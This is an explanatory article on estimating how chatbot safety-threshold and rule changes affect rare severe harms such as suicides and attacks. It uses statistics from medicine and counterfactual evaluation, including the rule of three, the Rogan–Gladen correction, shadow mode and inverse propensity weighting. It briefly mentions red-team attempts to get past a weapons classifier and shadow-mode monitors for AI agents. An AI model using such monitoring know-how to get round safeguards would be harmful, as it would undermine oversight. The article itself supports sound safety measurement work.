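# Forecasting how a safety policy change will affect rare, severe harm

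## What a safety policy change is and what has to be estimated

A safety policy change is any change to a threshold, a content rule or a response rule that alters what an online service blocks, answers or escalates. Companies that run chatbots and social networks make such changes often. An engineer may adjust one number in a detection system, or executives may rewrite a rulebook, as Meta's did when they loosened its moderation rules in January 2025. Whoever approves the change wants to know how it will affect the severe outcomes the rules exist to prevent, chiefly deaths and attacks. These are events in the world rather than bad conversations, and they are so rare that a company's pre-release tests will almost never contain one. Forecasts therefore rest on indirect evidence, gathered with methods from machine learning, clinical trials and drug safety.

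### From a score to an action

Large services screen messages with classifiers, models that sort content into categories. A classifier usually produces a score, and a separate rule turns the score into a decision. The cut-off above which the system acts is called the threshold. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers who use the company's screening model, gives the example of a frame from a war film. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scores the frame 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. It flags the frame as violent but not as graphic.

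Moderation scores measure different things. OpenAI's scores represent the model's confidence that content belongs in a category. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a moderation model whose score, from 0 to 100, is meant to track severity, with suggested cut-offs of 20 for a strict service, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. Of the cases a service used to stop, raising the threshold lets through the mildest if the score tracks severity, but the ones the model is least sure about if it tracks confidence. Those uncertain cases may include a person in real danger who writes indirectly.

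Lowering the threshold raises the classifier's sensitivity, the share of harmful cases it catches, but reduces its specificity, the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. Raising the threshold does the reverse. Systems can balance the two very differently. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) reports that the small open model Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless content and missed 8% of the harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54% on the same test items. One of Llama's false alarms was a sentence about how hard and how freeing it had been to come out to one's parents. About half the test items were harmful, a very different share from that in real traffic, so these error rates may not carry over.

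A threshold is a useful control only if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before it answers and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving the threshold between them changes almost nothing. Accuracy also varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a score of 0.83 for detecting statements of self-harm intent and 0.67 for self-harm instructions, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms across all thresholds and on which 1 is perfect. The same 0.1 shift in threshold can therefore add far more errors in one category than in another. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the scores, and warns developers that they may need to recalibrate their thresholds, since a threshold of 0.8 may flag different content after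 an upgrade.

Responses above the threshold also vary a good deal. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, shows a banner with crisis resources when its classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a longer process for violence. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff read it in context. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case up for deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. This test for notifying the police is also a threshold, but not a numerical one. OpenAI calls its criteria flexible, since a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack. The referral threshold disputed after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, was also not numerical. For self-harm, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact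 in ChatGPT* describes a gentler option, in which reviewers can have a brief notice, without chat details, sent to a person the user has chosen.

Companies seldom announce that they have moved a threshold. OpenAI did so in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It acknowledged that some content had got past its blocks, usually because the classifier had underestimated how severe it was, and said it was "tuning those thresholds". It did not publish the old or new values.

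### Rules that change behaviour without a threshold

Instructions and training, rather than a cut-off, determine much of what a chatbot does in a dangerous conversation. Anthropic gives Claude standing instructions before every conversation and trains it by rewarding appropriate answers. In October 2025, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its written statement of how its models should behave, partly to have them pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), staff then wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, trained the model on them and measured how often its answers complied.

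A change of this sort can alter any reply, including replies to people whom no classifier would flag. It can also alter what counts as a true case, so that sensitivity figures from before and after the change measure different things. Ding and colleagues tested this by grading 4,000 items for severity and setting the boundary between safe and unsafe at three different levels. One moderation model, Qwen3Guard, lost 19.2% of its score on user prompts between the strictest definition and the loosest, even though the researchers chose a new threshold for each. A company that changes its definition of harm therefore cannot rely on adjusting the threshold to make its old classifier fit.

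### System error, proxy and severe outcome

Discussions of chatbot safety often confuse three rates. The first is *system error*, or how often the classifier misses a true case or flags a harmless one. The second is how often a risky conversation goes badly, for instance because the chatbot gives a reply its own guidelines forbid. This is a *proxy*, a more frequent and measurable event that stands in for severe harm. The third is how often people actually come to severe harm.

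OpenAI's October 2025 post reports both a prevalence and a change in a proxy for harm. The company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This is a prevalence, the measured share of users who fall in a category over a stated period. The company also estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm had become 65% less frequent, which is a change in a proxy. The post gives no figure for deaths or injuries, and we can't infer from it that those fell by 65% or any other amount. A person may still die after receiving a reply that follows every guideline, and many poor replies lead to no harm.

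Even the proxy depends on how it is measured. On OpenAI's tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compliance rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell by about 61%, close to the 65% fall that OpenAI estimated in real use. On its tests about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, an 89% fall in failures, but the estimated fall in real use was again 65%. OpenAI chooses test conversations that are likely to draw bad replies, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Conversation length also matters. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test scenarios, which varied in severity.

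Someone also has to judge what "badly" means. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit coalition of AI companies and civil society groups, says the industry has no common position on how to identify suicidal thoughts or respond to them appropriately. Proxy rates from different companies are therefore hard to compare.

### The quantity to estimate

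Statisticians call the quantity that a study aims at its estimand. For a change that makes a detection system catch fewer true cases, it is

extra severe outcomes = N × r × Δs × q

N is the number of users in a period, and r is the share of them at risk. Δs is the drop in sensitivity, so a stricter rule gives a negative result, meaning outcomes averted. The preventable-outcome probability, q, is the chance that a missed case ends in a severe outcome that intervention would have averted.

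In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1 billion weekly users, and 1 in 1,000 of them is in an acute-risk conversation. The company raises its classifier's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9.

| Invented example, per week | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| People in an acute-risk conversation | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Cases caught | 900,000 | 800,000 |
| Cases missed | 100,000 | 200,000 |
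| False alarms | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of flagged cases that are true | 15% | 44% |

After the change, the system misses 100,000 more people a week. That means one more severe outcome a week if q is 1 in 100,000, or 100 more if q is 1 in 1,000. To reviewers, though, the change looks like a clear improvement, because the positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases that are true cases) nearly triples. This share was low before the change because true cases are so scarce. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

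The invented figures are close to the real scale. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If the 0.15% estimate from a year earlier still held, about 1.8 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and the same ten-point loss of sensitivity would add 180,000 missed cases. The forecast would then range from about 2 to 180 extra severe outcomes a week. Replacing the invented N and r with real ones less than doubles the forecast, while the two values of q differ by a factor of 100. A company can know N precisely and can improve its estimates of r and Δs by labelling more data, but this won't narrow the range much while q is this uncertain.

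Three things make q hard to estimate. It is lower than the chance that a missed case ends in a death, because some people would die despite the intervention. It also depends on the intervention, since there is no reason to expect a banner with a helpline number to avert the same share of deaths as a visit from the police. Finally, q has to be estimated for the marginal cases, the people who score between 0.8 and 0.9, and they may be in more or less danger than the average person the classifier flags.

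The formula also covers only one side of the ledger, and stricter rules can harm people too. A false alarm that triggers a banner costs little. One that closes an account, alarms a relative or brings officers to the door can cost a great deal, and in August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Over-flagging, as Hu points out, silences users and overwhelms human reviewers, and a swamped reviewer probably reaches the real emergency later. Hu weighs the two errors with a simple cost formula,

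R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where π is the share of content that is harmful, FA the false-alarm rate, Miss the miss rate, and λ the number of false alarms that one miss is worth. In the invented example the higher threshold avoids 4 million false alarms at the price of 100,000 misses, so it comes out ahead unless a miss is worth more than 40 false alarms.

Whether preventing one miss is worth 40 false alarms depends largely on q. If q is 1 in 100,000, the company accepts one severe outcome for every 4 million false alarms it avoids. If q is 1 in 1,000, it accepts one for every 40,000. False alarms may also carry a small chance of severe harm, for example if a frightened person stops seeking help. If that chance were 1 in 4 million, the higher threshold would prevent one severe outcome a week by reducing false alarms, enough to offset the low estimate of the harm from misses. We then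 couldn't tell from these numbers whether the higher threshold increases or reduces severe harm overall.

This arithmetic describes the mechanical effect, which is what the change does if everyone behaves as before. People may also adapt to a new rule by confiding more or less in the chatbot or by learning to avoid its filters, and this behavioural response changes N and r.

There are six proposed ways to get evidence about such a change. One is to re-score past traffic under the new rule, because the company's records contain the messages that the old and new rules would treat differently. Another is to replay past conversations through the changed system and count how often its new replies go wrong. Some researchers would extrapolate from the failures found in testing to failures too rare to appear in any test. Advocates of experiments argue that only a controlled rollout, with some users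 under the old rule and others under the new, shows the effect. Those who take drug regulation as their model would rely mainly on monitoring for harm after release, with a system for reporting and investigating it. Risk analysts would write down each step from missed case to severe outcome, put a range on every term, including q, and state the uncertainty along with the forecast.

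## What low base rates rule out

Low base rates limit all six kinds of evidence in the same way. A company can test a million conversations, or put a million users under each of two rules, and learn almost nothing about an event that happens to one person in ten million. The formulas that show this are short enough to work by hand and are familiar from medicine, where researchers have long had to count rare side effects and screen for rare diseases.

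### A clean test

Suppose a company tries a new rule on a million conversations and no severe outcome follows any of them. If p is the chance of such an outcome per conversation, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this result the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A million clean conversations give a bound of 3 in a million, so the test can't rule out 3,000 severe outcomes across a billion conversations, though the true number may well be zero. The company would need 3 billion clean conversations to lower the bound to one severe outcome per billion.

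In the invented example of the raised threshold, the change causes between 1 and 100 extra severe outcomes a week among a billion users. A random million of those users would suffer between 0.001 and 0.1 of them a week on average. Even at the high end, a one-week test on a million people has about a 90% chance of including none of these extra outcomes.

The rule also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones and that someone would have noticed a severe outcome. If the company learned of only a tenth of such outcomes, the bound would be 30/n, or 30,000 across the billion.

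### Comparing two rules

Running the old and new rules side by side, on separate groups of users, does not get round the problem. For rare events, the number of users needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who suffer the event. The sum on top is there because the variance of the difference between the two measured rates is about (p₁ + p₂)/n. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Requiring a difference of 1.96 standard errors keeps the risk of a false finding at 5%, and the further 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use the same two terms to work out the smallest weekly change that the image-sharing site Pinterest can detect in its own safety figures.

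| Rate under the old rule | Change to detect | Users needed per group | Expected events, old rule and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Doubling | 2.4 million | 24 and 47 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% rise | 165 million | 1,650 and 1,810 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Doubling | 24 million | 24 and 47 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% rise | 1.65 billion | 1,650 and 1,810 |

The last column is the same for both base rates because the precision of the comparison depends on the number of events and hardly at all on the number of people who were unharmed. A company that wants to detect a 10% rise has to wait for about 3,500 deaths or attacks. The bottom row requires 3.3 billion users across the two groups, nearly three times the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026.

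The invented example is harder still, because people also die for reasons that have nothing to do with a chatbot. Suppose that under the old rule, 2,000 of every billion users die by suicide in an average week, and that the higher threshold adds between 1 and 100 deaths to that number. If it adds 100, each group needs 3.2 billion user-weeks of data. A billion users split evenly between the two groups would provide that in under seven weeks, provided the company learned of every death. If it adds 1, each group needs about 31 trillion user-weeks, and the experiment would take some 1,200 years. An experiment on the entire user base could therefore detect the largest forecast increase, but it could not feasibly distinguish the smallest from no effect.

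More common events are far easier to compare, which is the main advantage of proxies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that disallowed replies fell from 12.6% to 6.7% between two versions of the model on a set of difficult conversations involving self-harm intent. By the formula, detecting a fall of that size takes about 400 conversations per version, whereas detecting a doubling in deaths takes millions of users. But this test, like some other OpenAI tests, is deliberately hard, so the 12.6% does not correspond to any rate in ordinary traffic.

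### How many flags are right

Flagged conversations are another common proxy, and low base rates distort them in a different way. The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, is

PPV = s × π / (s × π + f × (1 − π))

where s is the sensitivity, π is the base rate, and f is the false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless cases the classifier flags (one minus the specificity). In the invented example, where π is 0.1%, the higher threshold cuts s from 90% to 80% and f from about 0.5% to about 0.1%, which is why the share of correct flags rises from 15% to 44%.

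OpenAI's comparison with disease screening uses a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000. If a test for such a condition has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it flags have the condition. Among a million people, 100 have the condition, and the test finds 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 who don't have it, which is 9,999 people.

A test sensitive enough to find all 100 cases would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.009%.

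The number of flags is therefore a poor guide to the number of people in danger. When the company in the example raises its threshold, weekly flags fall by 69%, from 5.9 million to 1.8 million, but as many users are at risk as before. Someone who tracked only flags might conclude that the change had made users safer.

### Correcting a measured rate

If a company knows how often its classifier errs, it can work back from the flag rate to the true prevalence. The standard method is an estimator that Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in two steps. The measured rate m is the sum of the true cases the test catches and the harmless cases it flags by mistake:

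m = s × π + f × (1 − π)

Solving this for the true prevalence gives

π = (m − f) / (s − f)

At the old threshold in the invented example, the classifier flags 0.59% of users. Subtracting the 0.50% false-positive rate leaves 0.09%, and dividing by 89.5% gives the true rate of 0.1%. The subtraction makes most of the correction, and when the condition is rare, the company is subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

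Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women and girls (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had checked a common rapid test against a laboratory method and found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Using these values lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which the study estimated from just 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% if that person had tested negative, and below zero if a second person had tested positive.

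Impossible answers like that are a known problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the estimator to correct an AI model's judgements of whether two peer-review comments make a similar point. The model had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs in a calibration set, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Whenever the model matched fewer than 3.2% of the pairs in a larger collection, the corrected figure was negative and the researchers had to set it to zero.

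Conversations about suicide or psychosis are far rarer than 3.2%, so the tolerable error is far smaller. Suppose a company believes its classifier's false-positive rate is 0.10% when it is really 0.11%, and that sensitivity is 90%. If no user had the condition, the classifier would still flag 0.11% of them, and the formula would give a prevalence of 0.011%, or about 1 in 9,000. An error of 0.01 percentage points would therefore produce about as many apparent cases as a real condition that affects 1 person in 10,000. The same error can also create a false trend. If the true prevalence stayed at 0.01% while the false-positive rate rose from 0.10% to 0.11%, perhaps because users had begun to phrase things differently, the company would report that the problem had doubled.

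Sensitivity matters much less here. Dobi and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

Var(π) ≈ [Var(m) + π² × Var(s) + (1 − π)² × Var(f)] / (s − f)²

For a rare condition, π² is tiny, so even a rough estimate of sensitivity adds little error to the result. The factor (1 − π)² is close to 1, so almost all the uncertainty about the false-positive rate f carries over. Pinterest therefore spends most of its checking effort on harmless content. A company would need to check about 384,000 conversations known to be harmless to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence. It would need 38 million to get within 0.001 points, which is a tenth of a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

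Human reviewers also make mistakes. When Pinterest compared single reviewers with a majority vote of three, the majority's false-positive rate was 1.9 percentage points lower in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in another. The test items probably included more borderline content than ordinary traffic does, so the gap on typical items should be smaller, but it would have to be more than a hundred times smaller to fall to 0.01 points.

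Very low sensitivity causes a separate problem that the formula cannot fix. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that checked the work of automated transaction agents and found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one case it reported no defects, which left nothing to scale up. When such a judge does report defects, the true rate may be several times higher than the reported one. Under the paper's illustrative assumptions, if a judge reports defects in 10% of conversations, the true rate is 29% to 56%. A safety team whose classifier reports almost nothing should therefore find out how much the classifier misses before treating the result as reassuring.

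The correction also requires error rates that are accurate for the traffic being measured. Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity and specificity separately in each group being compared, unless there is good reason to think they are the same. For a safety policy change, that means validating the classifier again under the new rule, which takes another few hundred thousand labels if the condition is this rare.

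### Sampling where the cases are

The company can learn more from the same number of labels if it doesn't choose conversations purely at random. A random sample of 20,000 users from the invented example would include only about 20 who are at risk. The usual remedy is to divide the population into strata by classifier score, sample the high-score stratum much more heavily, and weight each sampled case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the company samples one in 600 users from a stratum, each sampled user counts as 600 in the total. The weights correct for the uneven sampling, so the estimate is right on average even when the classifier is poor.

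Every day, Pinterest samples content with a probability that rises with both its number of views and its risk score. An AI model labels the sample, and Pinterest reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%.

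Favoring high-risk items too heavily when sampling makes the estimate less precise. When the researchers raised the score to the fourth power to favor these items more, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the confidence interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. The few low-score items still sampled had very large weights, so a handful of them determined the estimate.

Low-score users pose the same problem in the invented example. Suppose the company splits 20,000 error-free labels evenly between users above and below the old threshold.

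| Invented example, old threshold | Flagged users | Users not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 5.9 million | 994.1 million |
| True cases among them | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Labels | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True cases expected in the sample | 1,525 | 1 |
| Users that each label represents | 590 | 99,410 |
| Standard error of the estimated cases | 21,000 | 100,000 |

The split cuts the standard error of the total from about 223,000, for a random sample of the same size, to about 102,000. But about 96% of the remaining variance comes from the users the classifier did not flag. There is a 37% chance that the sample of 10,000 contains none of the missed cases. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 298,000 missed cases, so the classifier's sensitivity could be anywhere between 75% and 100%. To estimate the number of missed cases to within 10%, the company would need about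 3.8 million labels from the unflagged users alone.

Labelling errors add to the problem, because each false positive in the low-score stratum adds 99,410 to the estimated number of missed cases. A labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make about ten such errors in 10,000 labels, and the estimate would exceed a million when the true number is 100,000. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which measures how often police crash reports mention pregnancy and harm to a fetus, avoids this by applying the Rogan–Gladen correction only within a set of likely hits. True cases are common enough in that set for the correction to work, whereas the corrected count would be meaningless across all the reports, where about one in a thousand is a true case. However, this method doesn't count cases outside the set.

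The effect of a threshold change is easier to forecast than this suggests. Moving the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 affects only the 4.1 million users who score in between, of whom 100,000, about 1 in 41, are at risk. With 10,000 labels from that band, the company could estimate the number of extra missed cases to within about 12%, without knowing much about the other 994 million users. A change to the chatbot's instructions or training, however, can alter the replies any user receives, including people in danger whom the classifier scores near zero, so the company can't limit its sampling to one band.

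### Published prevalence figures

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 show how much this matters in practice.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two columns don't always measure the same thing. For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The categories overlap because one person can show signs of several. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, the figures come to 1.2 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

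OpenAI calls these its best current estimates. It warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly, and that they may shift as its definitions and methods develop. It has not published the sensitivity or false-positive rate behind them, and does not say whether it corrected for either. If the 0.15% were a raw flag rate from a classifier with 90% sensitivity, the true figure would be 0.11% with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and 0.01% with a false-positive rate of 0.14%. If the classifier had no false positives but missed half the cases, the true figure would be 0.30%. False positives could distort the message figure for psychosis and mania more easily. That figure is 0.01%, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% could account for nearly all of it.

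Counting users can also magnify a classifier's errors on individual messages. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of messages, and its mistakes are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag. That chance is several times the share of users in any row of the table, so a company has to check flagged users again before it counts them.

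Clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when judging ChatGPT's replies, but OpenAI has given no comparable figure for how often they agree on whether a user is at risk. They would probably disagree fairly often about that too, especially when the signs are indirect, and those disagreements would matter more because the prevalence estimates depend on labels of user risk.

Newer prevalence figures are scarce. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February but does not revise the prevalence estimates. Anthropic's December 2025 account of its work on suicide and self-harm reports how well Claude responds in such conversations, but not how common they are.

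In a study of a related problem, Anthropic researchers used a privacy-preserving tool to examine about 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The Decoder reported that they found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Even the rarest category would contain about 250 conversations, enough to keep the random sampling error to around 12%. But a false-positive rate of 0.017% would produce that many by mistake, and a larger sample would add more false positives.

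## First view: re-score past traffic under the new rule

A company that wants to raise a threshold already has much of the evidence it needs in its logs, which hold the score of every past message. An analyst can apply the new threshold to last month's traffic and list every decision that would have been different. This is the simplest kind of counterfactual policy evaluation, which uses data gathered under the old rule to estimate what would have happened under the new one. It takes days rather than months, exposes no users to an untested rule, and directs reviewers to the few users the change affects.

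*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) uses Bing's advertising system to work out when replaying old data gives a valid answer. The analyst has to know every step that links the change to the quantity of interest. Replay recovers the decisions under a new threshold exactly, because the system makes each decision by comparing two numbers. But no one can write a program for the many steps between a decision and a death. Re-scoring can therefore measure the drop in sensitivity well, but it can't supply q, the preventable-outcome probability.

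### The threshold sweep

A threshold sweep repeats the calculation for a range of cut-offs. The analyst takes each user's highest score in a recent week and works out whom the system would have flagged at 0.80, 0.81 and so on. Reviewers then label a random sample of the users whose treatment would change, ideally without seeing the scores, and the analyst scales up the result to all of those users.

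In the invented example, a random sample of 10,000 of the 4.1 million users who score between 0.8 and 0.9 would include about 244 true cases, giving an estimate of roughly 88,000 to 112,000 extra missed cases a week. At five minutes per user, the labelling would take about 830 hours, which is a small amount of work for a company with a billion users. Reviewers' mistakes could matter more than the sampling error. If they wrongly marked 1% of the harmless users in the band as at risk, the estimate would rise by 40,000.

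The same labels show where the true cases fall within the band. Suppose 2.9 million of the 4.1 million users score below 0.85, but only 110 of the 244 true cases do.

| Invented example, per week | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 5.9 million | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |
| True cases caught | 900,000 | 855,000 | 800,000 |
| False alarms | 5.0 million | 2.1 million | 1.0 million |
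| Share of flagged cases that are true | 15% | 29% | 44% |
| False alarms avoided per extra miss, against the previous column | – | 63 | 21 |

A company that considers a miss as bad as 30 false alarms would do better to stop at 0.85 than to make the whole move. The whole move avoids an average of 40 false alarms per extra miss, so the company would approve it if it looked only at the average, but the second half avoids only 21 per extra miss.

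A sweep describes only the weeks it covers, and traffic changes over time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked how often ChatGPT misbehaved in various ways. The rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain part of that. An analyst should therefore repeat the sweep on several recent weeks to see whether the result changes.

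### Shadow mode

Old logs contain no scores from a new classifier. The company can run the classifier on stored messages, if it has kept them, or use shadow mode, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places after offline tests and before a limited release. In shadow mode, both rules evaluate each live message and the system records both decisions, but only the old rule's decision takes effect. Analysts then separate the cases that only the old rule would stop from those that only the new rule would stop, and reviewers label a sample of each.

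Anthropic tested a new safeguard this way on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting December 1, 2025. The safeguard blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a first check, which takes little compute, passed about 5.5% of traffic to a more powerful classifier, and that the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. That baseline is uncertain, because Anthropic had found that the original system's refusal rate on real traffic was not significantly higher than the rate without it. Cunningham and colleagues list 0.073% for the last-generation system in their own comparison, which would make the drop about 30%.

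The 0.05% is more useful as an upper limit on the false-positive rate, which would be about that high only if every one of those refusals were a mistake. The company learned this limit without refusing anyone. The figure doesn't measure sensitivity, so the team had to test that separately by having people try to get past the safeguard.

A high rate of agreement between the old and new rules can also mislead. When nearly all traffic is harmless, even a checker that never blocks anything will almost always agree with the old system, so the disagreements are what matter. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes a safety checker for AI agents called Nous, which ran in shadow mode beside an older rule-based system for 30,204 calls and agreed with it on 99.47% of them. Nous would have blocked 161 calls that the older system allowed, and the developers counted 157 of these as correct and 4 as mistakes. But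 the count of 157 is based on a review of only a sample, and the reviewer was Nous's developer, who could see its verdicts.

Shadow mode is also good at finding simple faults. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an AI agent's monitor that was meant to catch fabricated, repetitive text. On its first day in shadow mode, the monitor raised a false alarm over a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared. The alarm would have recurred daily. The offline test had missed the fault because it included only four clean cases. The monitor was fixed the same day and then ran for 26 days without an alarm. This is good evidence that the fix worked, but it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real fabrication.

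### Outcomes that the old rule hides

Re-scoring cannot easily show what would have happened to the people whose treatment changes. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person, so the known outcomes come only from defendants whom judges chose to release.

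Past records are more useful for evaluating a stricter rule than a more lenient one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company on whether a machine could replace its loan officers. When the machine was stricter than the officers, the company could check its repayment records to see whether the borrowers the machine would have rejected had defaulted. It had no such records for applicants whom only the machine would have approved, because they never received loans.

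Predicting the effect of a new threshold is harder in chatbot safety than in lending, whether the threshold goes up or down. A lender knows that someone who receives no loan can't default on it, but a person who sees a helpline banner may still die. Suppose a company wants to lower its threshold from 0.8 to 0.7. Users between those scores received no intervention, so the stricter rule could have prevented at most the deaths that occurred among them. Even if the company learns of those deaths, its records don't show how many the intervention would have prevented. The company has even less evidence if it wants to raise the threshold to 0.9, because everyone between 0.8 and 0.9 received the intervention and no one can see how they would have fared without it.

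The old rule can also distort the count of missed cases. A reviewer can judge from the text whether a user was at risk, whether or not the system intervened, so this label isn't selective the way a death is. But an intervention at 0.85 may end or redirect the conversation. Without it, the user might have written something that scored 0.95 a few messages later, and the new rule would have caught the case. The 100,000 extra misses in the example would then be an overestimate. Shadow mode has the same flaw when it tests a looser rule, because the old rule still interrupts conversations.

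### Reweighting, and why a fixed threshold defeats it

Statisticians have a standard remedy when the old rule took different actions with different probabilities. They look only at the cases where the old action happens to match what the new rule would do, and they give more weight to those where the match was unlikely. This is the inverse propensity estimator:

V = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × Mᵢ / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

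For each user i, xᵢ is the information the system had and aᵢ is the action it took. The outcome rᵢ is 1 if a severe outcome followed and 0 otherwise. Mᵢ is 1 if the new rule would have taken the same action and 0 otherwise. The propensity p is the probability that the old rule would choose that action. If the old rule had a 1 in 20 chance of leaving a user alone and did so, that user counts as 20 similar users. V estimates the rate of severe outcomes under the new rule.

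The doubly robust estimator, which Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) brought to this problem in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, adds a model m that predicts the outcome of each action:

V = (1/n) × Σ [ m(xᵢ, new action) + Mᵢ × (rᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ) ]

The model makes a prediction for everyone, and the real outcomes correct it wherever the two rules agree. The estimator's bias is the average of the product of the model's error and the relative error in the propensity p, so the estimate is right on average if either the model or the propensities are accurate. Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine public datasets, keeping only one randomly chosen piece of feedback per item. Both weighted estimators were unbiased, the doubly robust one was less noisy, and the prediction model alone was badly biased.

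Their test chose actions at random, whereas a fixed threshold determines the action from the score. Every user who scored 0.85 got the intervention, so the old rule had zero probability of leaving such a user alone. For all 4.1 million users in the band, the old and new actions differ and Mᵢ is 0. The inverse propensity estimator therefore counts no harm among these users, even if 100 of them would die under the new rule, and its output gives no sign of the error. The doubly robust estimator keeps the model's predictions for the band but has no outcomes to correct them. The model was fitted to untreated users only at scores below 0.8, so the estimate is an extrapolation. Any error in it carries over in full to the result, and more data collected under the old rule would not reduce that error.

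Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, or positivity. It requires that each kind of person have some chance of receiving each action. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because experts always make the same decision in cases they find easy. Reviewers who handle threats of violence presumably refer every explicit and imminent plan to the police, so the company never learns what would happen if they didn't.

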